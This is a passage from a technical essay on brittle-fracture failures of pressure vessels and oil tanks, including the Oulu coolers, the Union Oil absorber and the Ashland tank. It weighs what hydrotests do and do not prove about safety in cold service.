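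Soon afterwards, on 6 May 1966, a boiler drum for the Cockenzie power station in Scotland exploded during a hydrotest on site. The 164-ton drum was made of the same general type of steel as the converter. Theobald gives the temperature that morning as 44 °F (about 7 °C) and the pressure at failure as 3,980 psi, or 27 N/mm². The official inquiry traced the fracture to a crack beside a nozzle, which had probably formed while the fabricator was heating the drum to relieve stresses. As in the earlier case, the inquiry led to a recommendation about inspection, that inspectors examine nozzle welds and other highly stressed places after the last heat treatment, preferably with ultrasound.

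There is a stronger case that cold caused the failure of the Cockenzie drum than that of the converter. The drum had already withstood its design pressure and broke at 43% above it, and its design temperature was about 390 °C. In hot steel the same crack might have gone a long time without breaking the drum. It would still have been a hazard, because every start and stop of a boiler loads such a crack again and can make it grow. Irvine also notes that fatigue was the most common known cause of cracks found in service in vessels as well built as these. The failure revealed a flaw that earlier inspections had either missed or been made too early to find.

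### The Robert Jenkins vessel

The third vessel had a thinner wall and much poorer steel. TWI's *Robert Jenkins pressure vessel* describes a vessel 34 metres long, in two sections bolted together. The fabricator had given the wider section a post-weld heat treatment, but not the narrower one, whose wall was 28 mm thick. The fracture started beside a manhole in the narrower section, ran 4.3 metres through the shell and into the domed end, and then stopped. TWI gives neither the date nor the test pressure, but the plate followed a 1967 version of its standard, so the vessel failed in 1967 or later.

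The steel was a grade for service at intermediate and high temperatures. The mill had supplied it as rolled, with a coarse grain, and the plate where the fracture began absorbed only 8 to 20 joules in the Charpy test at 10 °C. This low toughness might never have mattered in a hot vessel. The hydrotest may have been the first time the steel carried a heavy load outside its intended temperature range.

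The crack that broke the vessel was 115 mm long and went about halfway through the wall. It lay on the outer surface, at the edge of the weld around a reinforcing plate. Investigators again suspected hydrogen. The steel contained 0.33% carbon, and rapid cooling had left zones beside the weld more than twice as hard as the plate. The welders had dried their electrodes for an hour at 150 °C, as the manufacturer recommended, but the investigators thought this was too little for steel that hardened so much. The crack may instead have begun when thin films of metal between the grains melted during welding and pulled apart, with hydrogen extending it later.

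The investigators calculated the stress intensity at the crack and measured the fracture toughness of the plate at 12 °C. The two values were close, which is good evidence that the crack, the stress and the cold steel together are enough to explain the failure without a shock load or a faulty gauge.

The lack of heat treatment mattered mainly because of residual stress. The investigators heat-treated samples of the welds and found that this lowered the peak residual stresses but hardly improved toughness at hydrotest temperatures. The formula for small cracks gives a rough idea of how much the lower stress would matter. For a crack 14 mm deep, the stress intensity is about 35 MPa√m if the metal is at half its yield strength, and about 70 MPa√m if residual stress has raised it to yield. The real crack was too deep for the formula to be accurate, but the comparison suggests that heat treatment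 could have kept the vessel from breaking without making the steel any tougher.

By the same calculation, the vessel's safety in service would have depended on staying warm. Working pressure is lower than test pressure, but where welding has already brought the metal close to yield, the lower pressure reduces the stress at the crack only a little. A hurried restart after a winter shutdown could have been enough to break the vessel. TWI recommends tougher, fine-grained steel to protect against fracture both in the hydrotest and in service, if the temperature falls below its normal operating level.

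If the operators would have reliably heated the vessel before pressurising it, the test destroyed a vessel that was usable, at least until the crack grew. But few owners would knowingly accept a vessel with a crack as long as a hand and halfway through its wall. A careful examination after welding should have revealed the crack much more cheaply, because it was open to the outer surface, unlike the cracks in the ammonia converter, which were hidden inside a thick joint.

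### Tests left overnight

Temperature can also change during a test. Pense (1988), in *Failure Avoidance in Welded Fabrication*, describes a vessel for storing liquefied gas, 28 metres long with a wall about 21 mm thick. The crew filled it with sump water that was below 15 °C, and perhaps below 10 °C, then raised the pressure to about 1.6 times the working pressure and held it there for hours. The vessel reportedly broke during the night, when nobody was present. The fracture ran along much of the vessel and also cut it in two.

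The vessel broke under steady pressure, and Pense does not explain the delay. The metal may have cooled overnight until its toughness fell below the stress intensity, or the crack may have grown slowly until it reached the critical size. Either would make the absence of a shock load at Fawley easier to explain, since a crack already close to running needs only a small change to start.

Hydrogen had also started this crack, which was at the edge of a short repair weld made to tidy up the surface beside a nozzle. A weld only an inch long loses its heat quickly to the cold plate around it, and the rapid cooling leaves a hard zone that cracks easily. Nobody had thought of the nozzles as critical. Inspectors had radiographed the main seams but could make only surface checks on the nozzles because of their design.

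The fabricator had built several similar vessels without trouble, but most of the earlier batches of steel had a transition temperature of about −10 °C. For this batch it was about 20 °C, well above the temperature of the water. Pense traces the difference to the fabricator's purchasing department, which still asked the mill to heat its strength-test samples as if the vessel would later go through a post-weld heat treatment. The fabricator had dropped that treatment to save money. Heating weakens the steel slightly, so the mill raised the alloy content to make sure the samples passed. The samples had a strength of 680 megapascals and passed. The unheated plate in the vessel had a strength of 740 megapascals, above the permitted maximum, and the extra alloy content also made it less tough and harder to weld.

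Pense calls this a "good" failure, because the last check in the system found the problem and nobody was hurt. The description is fair, though the vessel might have survived for some time in service. At working pressure, the same crack would have run only if the steel were appreciably colder. A storage vessel might well get that cold in a hard frost, or if a leak of liquefied gas chilled the wall. The failure also helped the fabricator improve other vessels it was already building from the same batch of steel. It inspected all their nozzle welds, preheated the plate before repairs, banned very short repair welds and heat-treated the finished vessels before testing them. It also planned to test the toughness of the pieces cut out for nozzles, and to heat the test water if the transition temperature turned out to be high.

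The thick-walled separator that cracked after a test paused at nightfall is a less convincing example of a "good" failure. Benac and colleagues attribute the crack to cold water and report no fault in the recent work on the vessel. The separator had held the pressure the crew reached on the first evening, but that result no longer applied the next morning, when the metal was colder. The crew nevertheless continued as if it were the same test. Heavy steel full of water also warms slowly, so the rising air temperature in the morning is a poor guide to the temperature of the metal.

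The separator must have had a flaw to crack, and a cold start in service might eventually have cracked it too. But of all these vessels, it is the one most plausibly saved by warmer conditions. If the crew had measured the shell temperature before restarting the pumps, they would have known to wait or heat the water. Under the American code, testers should now bring the vessel and the water to the same temperature before they raise the pressure.

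## The Oulu ammonia coolers, which passed their test and broke in service

On 19 March 1970, several high-pressure coolers broke at the Typpi Oy ammonia plant in Oulu, Finland, although they had all passed their hydrotest. TWI puts the working pressure at 230 bar, 58% of the test pressure. The test pressure must therefore have been about 400 bar, 72% above the working pressure, compared with 30% in the earlier worked example.

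The coolers failed at their head chambers, which were forged steel cylinders about a metre across with walls 85 to 150 mm thick. The maker machined each forging close to its final size, held it at 950 °C for four hours, quenched it in oil and tempered it at 675 °C. Welders then laid mild steel over the face of the tube-plate, the thick disc that holds the ends of the cooling tubes, finishing around its rim, where it met the chamber wall. After a post-weld heat treatment at 560 to 580 °C, machinists skimmed the rim weld and inspectors checked the area with a dye that seeps into surface cracks. They inspected again, using dye and ultrasound, before the leak test and hydrotest.

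About a year passed between the hydrotest and the coolers' first use. On the day of the failure, the plant had just restarted after a two-week shutdown. The air was at −3 °C, and the process stream entered the coolers at 10 °C and left at 3 °C. The plant had been at working pressure for about an hour when two of the four head chambers, A and B, suddenly fractured all the way around and threw pieces up to 250 metres. A third cracked extensively around its nozzles, and the fourth appeared undamaged. People working nearby had noticed no leak before the failure, and the recorded conditions were normal.

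The investigators concluded from the bent equipment and the positions of the pieces that chamber B had failed first. Its fracture started at a small oxidised crack at the edge of the rim weld. The fracture in chamber A started beside a nozzle weld, where the investigators found no defect. TWI does not explain why chamber A broke, but the failure of B probably loaded it in a way that the hydrotest had not.

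### Certificates for a different piece of steel

The chambers' certificates listed Charpy energies of 80 to 180 joules at 0 °C, but samples from the broken chambers averaged 12 joules at the same temperature. The steel's chemical composition was within specification. The difference came from how fast the steel cooled after it left the furnace at 950 °C.

The maker had taken the certified samples from a separate test ring, which cooled much faster than the massive chamber. Rapid cooling turns this kind of steel into martensite, a hard structure that becomes tough when tempered. The chamber cooled too slowly for that and formed upper bainite. This structure is usually strong but not very ductile, so an ordinary strength test would probably not have revealed the problem.

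Unlike the Charpy tests specified for the Wolverhampton converter, those for the Oulu coolers were done at a suitable temperature, 0 °C, which was close to the coolers' working temperature. However, the tested steel had a different structure from the steel in the chambers. The liquefied-gas vessel that Pense describes had a similar problem, because the mill had heated the strength samples but nobody had heated the vessel.

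TWI concludes that acceptance tests should use material typical of the structure. This is difficult with a thick forging because the surface cools fastest in the oil, so a sample trimmed from the outside may be tougher than the metal deep in the wall. A sample from a test piece as thick as the chamber, quenched in the same way, would be more representative.

Drop-weight tests put the nil-ductility temperature of the chamber steel at +20 °C. The process stream was no warmer than 10 °C, so the metal was at least 10 °C below that temperature when it broke. In steel that cold, even a small crack is dangerous where residual stress is high. The post-weld heat treatment at Oulu had not relaxed the residual stress, and it had left hard zones beside the welds.

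However, the poor quench does not explain why the coolers passed the test and broke later, because the steel had the same structure both times. The quench left the steel brittle, which made the hydrotest a stricter check for cracks but also meant that a crack needed to grow much less before it became dangerous. An engineer who relied on the certificates would have greatly overestimated the size of crack that the chambers could tolerate.

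### How the margin disappeared

Counting only the stress from pressure, the coverage condition required the Oulu steel to keep at least 58% of its test toughness, provided the crack had not grown. If the crack becomes g times as deep, its stress intensity rises by a factor of √g, and the condition is

K_s / K_t ≥ √g × (σ_s / σ_t)

where K_s and K_t are the steel's toughness, and σ_s and σ_t the stress, in service and in the test. Growth and lost toughness therefore use up the same margin. The table shows how much the deepest crack that could have survived the Oulu test could then grow before the pass stopped covering service. The last column adds a residual stress equal to the working stress from pressure, as an illustration.

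| Test toughness kept in service | Permitted depth, pressure stress only | Permitted depth, with residual stress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 times the original | 1.9 times the original |
| 90% | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |
| 70% | 1.5 times | not covered even without growth |
| 60% | 1.1 times | not covered even without growth |

If the toughness had stayed the same, the crack could have almost tripled in depth, or almost doubled if residual stress is included. A crack that was shallower at the time of the test could have grown by a larger factor.

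TWI concludes that the crack in chamber B formed during the post-weld heat treatment, because the furnace heated this type of steel too quickly. It then grew by stress corrosion during the year between the hydrotest and the coolers' first use. In stress corrosion, chemical attack and steady tensile stress together drive a crack that neither would drive alone. Residual stress can supply the tension even in an empty vessel, so the test result was already becoming less reliable as evidence of the coolers' condition while they stood idle. TWI does not identify the chemical involved. TWI's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that small flaws that survive a proof test may also grow under repeated loading until they cause a failure.

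Crack growth may also have removed any benefit the chamber got from warm prestress. That benefit may have been small anyway, because steel with a nil-ductility temperature of +20 °C needs a fairly warm test to gain much from it.

In service, hydrogen from the process entered the steel and made it more brittle. Ammonia plants combine hydrogen with nitrogen under pressure, so the chambers were exposed to hydrogen whenever they ran. The hydrotest used water, so it could not reproduce this effect. TWI gives no figure for the loss of toughness.

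The metal may also have been colder in service than in the test, but TWI does not record the temperature of the hydrotest. Suppose the crew tested the coolers at 20 °C and the metal was at 5 °C when it broke. If the steel's T0 was 20 °C, the master curve gives a toughness in service of 83% of the test value. That T0 is a guess, but a T0 of 0 °C gives almost the same result, 81%. With the residual stress in the table, the deepest crack that could have survived the test could then grow by only about a quarter before the metal broke. If hydrogen removed another 11% of the toughness, that crack could break the metal without growing. If the crew tested at 5 °C, temperature did not reduce the margin, and crack growth and hydrogen must account for all of its loss.

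TWI says the failure shows that crack growth can remove the benefit of a hydrotest. There is good evidence that the crack grew, but TWI gives neither its original nor its final depth, so we cannot calculate whether growth alone would have broken the chamber. A second hydrotest just before the coolers entered service, with the water as cold as the process stream, would have covered the year's growth and the effect of temperature. Its margin would then have had to cover only hydrogen and later growth.

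### The Union Oil absorber

An absorber tower at Union Oil's refinery near Chicago also had a working pressure that was 58% of its hydrotest pressure. The tower used a solution of an amine, an organic base, to remove hydrogen sulphide from liquid propane and butane. On 23 July 1984 it broke in two at its working pressure. The explosion and fire killed 17 people, and the upper 14 metres of the tower landed about a kilometre away. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), a US government laboratory, investigated the failure. *Examination of a Pressure Vessel That Ruptured at the Chicago Refinery* (McHenry, Shives and colleagues, 1986) gives a hydrotest pressure of 345 psi (24 bar) and a working pressure of 200 psi (14 bar).

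Cold probably played little part in the fracture. The tower ran at 38 °C, well above the temperature of about 0 °C at which its plate absorbed 20 joules in a Charpy test. The first investigators on site suggested that propane evaporating from a leak might have chilled the metal, but the later analysis explained the fracture using toughness measured at 38 °C.

The original hydrotest could not have covered the weld that failed, because the weld did not yet exist. The fabricator built the tower in 1968, and it entered service in 1970. Two years later, inspectors found blisters where hydrogen had collected inside the steel, and in 1974 welders replaced a complete ring of the wall on site. McHenry and colleagues mention no pressure test after this repair, but they did not receive the repair procedures, so there may have been a test they did not know about.

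*Factors Affecting Inservice Cracking of Weld Zone in Corrosive Service* (Schmeilski, 1986), an article from the Illinois pressure vessel inspectorate, reports that the welders neither preheated the steel nor heat-treated it afterwards. The American code required neither step for this steel when it was one inch (25 mm) thick or less. The metal beside the new weld cooled quickly and reached a hardness of 45 on the Rockwell C scale. In industry experience, steel at 22 or below resists cracking even where it can absorb hydrogen, while steel above about 40 is quite susceptible. Following the code therefore did not make the weld suitable for this process.

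Cracks started in the hard metal at the inner surface. After a millimetre or two they reached softer steel, where they grew by a different process. Hydrogen atoms collected at small impurities and formed gas, and its pressure split the surrounding metal. These splits joined into a zigzag crack, which eventually went through more than 90% of the wall thickness along a length of about 800 mm.

The tower was inspected every two years, but Schmeilski describes the inspections as mainly visual, with ultrasonic measurements of wall thickness. These can find corrosion that thins the wall, but they can easily miss a narrow crack through it. Dye, magnetic particles or an angled ultrasonic beam would have been more likely to find the cracks.

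Repeating the hydrotest might not have helped much either. McHenry and colleagues estimate that the remaining wall tore when the crack was 93% of the way through, or about 24 mm deep. By the same reasoning, the original test pressure would have torn the wall when the crack was about 88% of the way through, or 22 mm deep. A hydrotest during the shutdown in spring 1984 would therefore have exposed the crack only if it was already within about 3 mm of the outer surface. This assumes that the remaining metal would tear. If hydrogen had made it brittle enough to cleave, the test could have found a shallower crack.

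The tower leaked for at least 15 minutes before it broke, and an operator was trying to close the inlet valve when he saw the leak growing. The stress along the tower was only 35 megapascals. *Analysis of the Catastrophic Rupture of a Pressure Vessel*, a later account by NIST (formerly NBS), puts this at roughly 10% of the steel's rated strength.

To find out why the leak became a complete fracture, McHenry and colleagues measured how far the tip of a crack could open before the crack ran. They calculated that the tip of the 800 mm crack had opened by 0.064 mm at working pressure. Samples cut from the tower withstood an opening of at least 0.17 mm, which suggested that the tower should have leaked without breaking. But the hydrogen had probably escaped from the samples since the accident, so they no longer represented the steel in service. When the investigators soaked new samples in an acid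 solution containing hydrogen sulphide, the opening they could withstand fell to between 0.064 and 0.096 mm.

NIST describes this as a loss of more than half the steel's resistance to fracture. But the opening is proportional to the square of the stress intensity, K, so the corresponding loss of toughness, measured as K, is about 25 to 40%. Counting only pressure, a steel that keeps at least 60% of its toughness still just meets the 58% condition if the crack does not grow. Hydrogen embrittlement alone would therefore not quite have used up the original margin, but the cracks had also grown through almost the whole wall.

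The embrittlement's contribution is also uncertain. The acid solution differed from the amine solution in the tower, and two samples tested in an amine solution after about an hour's immersion showed no loss of toughness. The calculation also left out residual stress, although the repair weld had not been stress-relieved. TWI's *Union Oil Amine Absorber Tower* cites a later assessment that included this stress and predicted failure even at the toughness measured without hydrogen. Hydrogen was clearly essential to crack growth, but the final fracture may not have depended on the further loss of toughness.

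Other refineries had similar cracks. *Potentially Hazardous Amine Absorber Pressure Vessels Used in Refinery Processing* (Miles, 1986), a memorandum for the US workplace safety regulator, gives early survey results in which about 60% of 24 amine absorbers had cracked. Among units that used the same amine as Union Oil, 12 out of 14 had cracked. Oil & Gas Journal's *Ways to Deal with Wet H2S Cracking Revealed by Study* says that inspections after the accident found many cracks so severe that owners replaced a significant number of vessels. Marsh (2023), in *Amine Absorber Catastrophic Failure*, recommends post-weld heat treatment for all equipment that handles this amine, whatever its operating temperature.

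## The Amer and Ashland oil tanks, which broke in winter

In winter the wall of an oil tank is usually warmer than the air outside, because the oil inside warms it. De Wit explains that the British tank standard BS 2654 allows for this by setting the metal's design temperature 10 °C above the lowest daily average air temperature at the site. The American standard, API 650, uses a similar formula. The allowance depends on what the tank holds, so a change of contents can make the steel colder even if the weather stays the same. Two tanks that broke in winter, one in the Netherlands and one in Pennsylvania, had begun holding a different oil only a few months earlier.

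### The Amer power station tank

The Dutch tank was 45 metres across and 12.5 metres high, and held fuel oil for the Amer power station. A few months before the tank failed, the station began filling it with a waxy oil. Wax collected on the inside of the wall and insulated the steel from the oil, so the wall cooled to the air temperature, −7 °C. Early on 27 December 1970, the wall tore from bottom to top. Oome's *Zwaan kleef aan*, a local account written a month later, describes how the wall came away from the floor and roof around two-thirds of the tank and swung open like a huge door. At least 9,000 tonnes of oil went into the river.

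The frost was not extreme. De Wit's guideline for old Dutch tanks with thick walls assumes that the metal may cool to −5 °C, which under the British formula corresponds to a day with an average air temperature of −15 °C. The Amer wall fell below −5 °C when the air was at only −7 °C, because the wax had removed the warming effect that the formula assumes.

The master curve gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. Cooling the poor steel of the earlier worked example from 3 °C to −7 °C lowers its toughness by about 9% and makes the critical crack about 18% shallower. A change that small would break a tank only if it already had a crack close to the critical size. The new oil also contained thin layers of water, which turned to steam explosively when they reached a heater inside the tank. De Wit says this put shock loads on the wall. The cooling and the shock loads came with the same oil,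 so it is hard to tell which mattered more. When Oome wrote, the experts had not yet agreed on a cause.

De Wit used an assumed design stress to calculate that the stress in the bottom ring was 83 megapascals, or 39% of the yield strength, the lowest figure for the four broken tanks he compares. Oome's figures of 16,000 tonnes of oil and a wall 22 mm thick at its foot suggest a stress of 90 to 100 megapascals. The load was ordinary, since the tank could hold 20,000 tonnes.

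De Wit does not say whether the Amer tank ever had a full hydrotest. Such a test would have loaded the wall more heavily than the oil did, but without wax on the steel or bursts of steam. Years of safe service with the previous oil had also not shown that the tank could withstand those conditions.

### The Ashland tank and its partial test

The American tank belonged to Ashland Petroleum and stood at Floreffe, on the Monongahela River upstream of Pittsburgh. It was 36.6 metres across and 14.6 metres high, with six rings of plate. The tank was second-hand. *Investigation into the Ashland Oil Storage Tank Collapse on January 2, 1988*, the NBS report by Gross, Yokel and colleagues (1988), says it was first built near Cleveland, Ohio, in about 1940.

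In its last years at Cleveland, the tank held No. 6 oil, a thick fuel that operators generally keep at about 66 °C. The wall had foam insulation from 1981. The tank's steel was tough at that temperature. NBS later found that samples from the bottom ring absorbed 50 to 70 joules in the Charpy test at 71 °C, but only about 8 joules or less at 4 °C and below.

In 1986 a crew cut the tank into plates with hand-held torches, scraped off the insulation and trucked the plates to Floreffe, where welders put them back together. Ashland then used the tank for No. 2 fuel oil, a lighter fuel, which it stored at 8 °C that winter. The tank had been in service for more than 40 years, but its steel had been warm in the most recent of them, so those years did not show that it was safe when cold. TWI's *Ashland storage tank* says that it had also held lighter oils at Cleveland, so it may have gone through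 some winters cold. Even if it did, those winters could not have tested the new welds, which were beside the old ones and added their own residual stress.

The checks on the rebuilt tank were weak. A contractor took 39 radiographs of the finished welds and rejected 22, mostly because of old weld metal left in place. Ashland made no repairs. API 650 also called for a hydrotest with the tank filled to its maximum working level of 14 metres (46 ft). In spring 1987 the crew ran a fire hose into the top of the tank for about two days, but filled it only to 1.5 metres (5 ft). They left the water in for several days and found no leaks.

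The flaw that later broke the tank was about 2.4 metres (8 ft) above the floor. The test water never reached that height and put almost no stress on that part of the wall. Passing the test was useful evidence that the floor and the lowest part of the wall did not leak, and the crew learned how the foundation settled under a light load, but the test provided no evidence about the steel above the waterline.

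On 2 January 1988 Ashland set out to fill the tank from two barges to 14 metres (46 ft), though at Floreffe the oil had never stood above 11.3 metres (37 ft). At about 5 pm the operator read the gauge at 45 ft 10 in, two inches short of the target, saw nothing unusual and went back to the office. Within five minutes the wall split from top to bottom. It tore away from the floor, unrolled until it was nearly straight and came to rest about 36 metres away. About a million gallons (3.8 million litres) of oil reached the river and contaminated the water supply of many towns downstream.

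When the tank broke, the air was at −3 °C, and Gross and colleagues calculate that the wall near the flaw was at about 0 °C. At about 7 that morning the air had been at −11 °C, the lowest temperature since the rebuilt tank went into service the previous August, and the same heat balance would put the wall at about −5 °C. Judging by the amounts pumped from the barges, the tank already held at least 11 metres of oil by then. It withstood that load but broke ten hours later, when the steel was slightly warmer and the tank held up to three metres more oil. The cold had made the steel brittle, but the extra oil probably started the fracture.

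### How the crack started

A brittle fracture leaves V-shaped marks on the broken surface that point back to its origin. At Floreffe they pointed to a flaw 19 mm long and 15 mm deep, in a wall 22 mm thick. The flaw lay just under the weld between the two lowest rings, close to where that weld met a vertical weld in the second ring. The steel at the flaw's surface had absorbed carbon, which showed that a cutting torch had made the flaw. Battelle, which Ashland hired to investigate, concluded that the flaw was already there before the tank was moved to Floreffe. NBS had no metal from that spot to check this, but found nothing to contradict it. TWI dates the flaw to before the original welding, which would mean it went unnoticed for more than 40 years.

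The oil produced a stress of 94 megapascals at the flaw. Battelle measured residual stress at a similar joint elsewhere in the tank and found values up to about 103 megapascals. NBS calculated the stress intensity at three stress levels, both for the flaw as found and for a crack of the same length through the full thickness of the wall. The table gives the results in MPa√m, with the original values in ksi√in in brackets.

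| Stress at the flaw | Flaw as found | Crack through the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Oil only, 94 MPa | 12 (10.7) | 16 (14.5) |
| Oil and measured residual stress, 198 MPa | 25 (22.7) | 34 (30.7) |
| Yield strength, 234 MPa | 30 (27.2) | 40 (36.7) |

The plate had a fracture toughness of 52 MPa√m (47.7 ksi√in) at 4 °C, which is higher than every value in the table. Allowing for plastic flow at the crack tip raises the largest value only to about 45. In sound plate, then, the flaw should at worst have broken through the last 7 mm of wall behind it and caused the tank to leak.

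Uneven settlement of the foundation could not explain the difference. NBS estimated that a local dip of about 12 mm would have added only about 3 megapascals of stress. Either the flaw had been larger than it looked, or the metal around it was less tough than the samples. Battelle examined the fracture with an electron microscope and saw no sign of a larger flaw. But the steel at the edge of the flaw was much harder than the rest of the plate, and hard steel of this kind is usually brittle. The hardness fell to normal within about 1.3 mm.

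The hard zone was too thin to cut a toughness specimen from, so NBS produced a similar one in bars from the tank's bottom ring. The team machined notches in the bars, heated some of them with a welding torch, and bent both heated and unheated bars at 4 °C until they broke. An unheated bar absorbed 29 joules, and two heated bars absorbed 12 and 13 joules. NBS estimated from these results that the hard zone had less than half the toughness of the plate, or under 27 MPa√m (25 ksi√in). The stress intensity of 34 for a crack through the wall is well above that.

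This estimate has a weakness. The energy needed to start a fracture rises roughly with the square of toughness, so a 57% drop in energy means toughness fell by only about a third, to around 34 MPa√m. This toughness is no lower than the stress intensity NBS compared it with. The comparison also assumes a crack that already went through the wall, but the stress intensity at the flaw as found was only 25 MPa√m.

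The hard zone in the tank may have been more brittle than the heated bars. It had absorbed carbon from the torch, and TWI believes that the heat of welding also caused strain ageing at the tip of the flaw, as at Fawley. The residual stress may also have been higher than Battelle measured, since stress beside a weld can reach the yield strength.

The stresses on the tank's last day provide a rough check of this explanation. Given the measured residual stress, the stress intensity at the flaw was about 22 MPa√m at dawn, when the tank held, and 25 MPa√m when it broke. If the fracture started from the flaw as found, the hard zone's toughness was probably between those values, which agrees with NBS's estimate. A higher residual stress would raise both values, but they would still be far below the plate's toughness. The explanation therefore seems sound, although the bending tests alone do not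 establish it.

### Why nothing stopped the crack

After crossing about a millimetre of hard metal, the crack entered ordinary plate, which had a toughness of 52 MPa√m, measured on stationary cracks. A stationary crack of that size would not have started to run there. But a moving crack gives the metal ahead of it less time to flow, so the plate resists it less. The crack's stress intensity also rose as it lengthened. By NBS's formula, the stress intensity of a crack through the wall would exceed even the stationary-crack toughness once the crack was about 45 mm long, if the residual stress still acted on it. At about 200 mm, the pressure of the oil would have been enough without any residual stress.

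NBS used drop-weight tests and a diagram by Pellini and Puzak to judge the chance that a running crack would stop, which engineers call crack arrest. It did not measure the plate's toughness against a running crack. The nil-ductility temperature was 16 °C (60 °F) for the bottom ring and 21 °C (70 °F) for the ring above. According to the diagram, a crack in steel below this temperature can keep running even when the stress is less than a tenth of the yield strength. The stress from the oil near the flaw was about 40% of yield, and the wall was 16 to 21 °C below its nil-ductility temperature. TWI gives a lower nil-ductility temperature of 10 °C, which matches NBS's result for thinner specimens from the bottom ring, but the wall was well below that too.

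Under Pellini and Puzak's 17 °C margin for plate stressed to half its yield strength, the wall would have stopped the crack only above about 33 to 38 °C. An unheated tank in Pennsylvania would seldom get that warm, even in summer. The same plates had been warmer than that at Cleveland, when they held hot No. 6 oil, so if a crack had started there, the tank would probably have leaked instead of bursting.

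Gross and colleagues concluded that owners should use steel tough enough to stop a crack, because inspection cannot guarantee that a tank has no flaws. *Ashland Tank-Collapse Investigation* (Gross, Smith and Wright, 1989) makes the same recommendation for tanks whose sudden failure would do unacceptable harm. The aim is for a crack to cause only a leak that the dyke around the tank can contain.

De Wit thinks this misreads the standards. He believes BS 2654 and API 650 are meant to prevent cracks from starting, and that the steels they accept could not stop a fast crack half a metre long. NBS's figures support him. API 650 required this kind of steel to absorb 15 foot-pounds (20 joules) in the Charpy test at the design temperature, but NBS cites research in which cracks did not stop in plate that absorbed less than 20 foot-pounds (27 joules). A tank that only just met the requirement could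 therefore still burst on its coldest day.

Even so, the Ashland tank shows the risk of relying only on preventing cracks from starting. The toughness rules in BS 2654 come from tests on welded plates about a metre square. The laboratory cuts a 10 mm notch through the plate in an embrittled zone, then pulls the plate. It passes if the metal at the notch stretches to about four times its yield strain without the plate breaking. De Wit considers it reasonable to assume that proper inspection would find any flaw that serious. The flaw in the Ashland tank did not go through the wall, but it was almost twice as long as the notch and lay in an embrittled zone, and nobody found it before the tank broke.

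Better inspection might have found the flaw. API 650 required a radiograph wherever a vertical weld met a horizontal one in the lowest ring, which NBS says would have included the site of the flaw. But a radiograph shows a narrow flaw clearly only if the beam is nearly in line with it, and NBS says only that the flaw might have been visible.

### Would a full hydrotest have helped?

A full hydrotest would have put more stress on the flaw than the oil did, because No. 2 oil has 0.87 times the density of water. The stress from the liquid is proportional to the depth above the flaw, so NBS's figure for the day of the collapse can be scaled to estimate the stress from other fillings.

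| Contents | Wall temperature | Stress from the liquid | Total with residual stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water to 1.5 m, spring 1987 | not recorded | about 0 MPa | 103 MPa |
| Oil to about 11 m, dawn on 2 January | about −5 °C | 70 MPa | 173 MPa |
| Oil to 14 m, at the collapse | about 0 °C | 94 MPa | 198 MPa |
| Water to 14 m, as API 650 required | depends on the season | 109 MPa | 212 MPa |

A full test in cold weather would almost certainly have broken the tank, unless the flaw or the metal around it changed after the test. With the wall near freezing, the steel would have been about as brittle as when the tank collapsed in January, and the total stress at the flaw would have been 7% higher. Gross and colleagues say only that the tank might have failed during a full test, which is too cautious for a test in cold weather. Such a failure would have kept the oil out of the river, but as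 NBS rightly notes, the sudden release of so much water would have been dangerous in itself. The actual collapse badly dented an empty tank next to it.

However, the crew tested the tank in late spring, and NBS thought that in warmer conditions a full test might have caused only a slow leak, or none. If the wall had been at 21 °C, the plate's toughness would have been about 56 MPa√m, compared with about 52 at freezing, so in January it would have kept about 93% of its test toughness. With the measured residual stress, the coverage condition also requires 93%, so for a crack in sound plate, a pass at 21 °C would have been just about enough to cover the coldest filling.

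The margin is so small because this steel was nearly as brittle at 21 °C as at 0 °C. At 41 °C its toughness was about 190 MPa√m. Passing a test with the wall at that temperature would have ruled out only very large cracks, so it would have been almost worthless as evidence that the tank was safe in January.

The flaw was in the hard zone, though, and nobody measured how that zone's toughness changed with temperature. NBS broke its heated bars only at 4 °C. It also bent one unheated bar at about 21 °C, which deformed without breaking. Bending a heated bar at that temperature would have given much better evidence of how the tank would have fared in a full test in spring. If the hard zone was still brittle at 21 °C, the crack would have started and the plate would probably have been too cold to stop it, so the tank would have burst with water in it. If the zone was tougher at that temperature,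 the tank could have passed the test and still broken in January.

De Wit argues that a full, warm test would have made the tank safer, because yielding would have blunted the tip of the flaw. Laboratory tests give this some support, since warm prestress generally raised the apparent toughness of the specimens. But those specimens were mostly tough when they were first loaded, and the Ashland plate became really tough only somewhere between 21 and 41 °C. The hard metal at the tip would also have yielded only at a much higher stress than ordinary plate. The total stress in the test, 212 megapascals, would have been below the plate's yield strength, so the test would have relaxed little of the residual stress except right beside the flaw.

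The tank may in effect have already had a warm overload. No. 6 oil is usually denser than No. 2, so if the owners at Cleveland ever filled the tank to the same height with hot No. 6 oil, the flaw was under more pressure then, in warm steel, than on the day the tank broke. That would still be consistent with de Wit's view, because the rebuilding put new weld metal beside the flaw, which could have undone any benefit, and he wants the test repeated after such work.

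Based on the available evidence, a full hydrotest in freezing weather would very probably have exposed the flaw, but one in spring might not have. It is even more doubtful that passing a spring test would have protected the tank, and with steel this poor, an owner could not safely have relied on that result.

De Wit advises owners of old tanks with thick walls to insulate them or keep them less than 75% full in winter. For the Ashland tank, that limit would have been about 11 metres of oil, roughly the level it withstood at dawn. NBS suggests moving a tank with brittle steel to heated service, fitting it with crack arresters or retiring it. In NBS's view, API 650 required Ashland to test steel that came without documents. The plates at Floreffe needed to absorb 20 joules at −15 °C. Charpy tests on a few bars cut from them before the tank was rebuilt would have shown that they absorbed less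 than half of that even at 4 °C.

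## The Longford heat exchanger, chilled far below normal operation

An oil tank seldom gets much colder than the air around it, but a vessel in a processing plant can if it loses the hot stream that keeps it warm. On 25 September 1998, at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, a heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100 °C lost its supply of hot oil and cooled to about −45 °C. It held its pressure while cold for about three hours, then broke a few minutes after the oil began to flow again. The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, which relies largely on a Royal Commission's findings, records two deaths and eight injuries.

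### How the exchanger lost its heat

Gas Plant 1 at Longford used a light oil, similar to kerosene, to absorb ethane, propane and other heavier components from chilled natural gas. Operators call the oil "lean" before it has absorbed anything and "rich" afterwards. Hot lean oil returning to the absorbers heated the rich oil to drive these components off. The two oils exchanged heat in several vessels, including GP905, the one that broke. Lean oil flowed through its shell, and rich oil through a bundle of tubes inside. A thick tube-plate held the tubes at each end, and a chamber welded to it, called the channel, carried the rich oil in or out.

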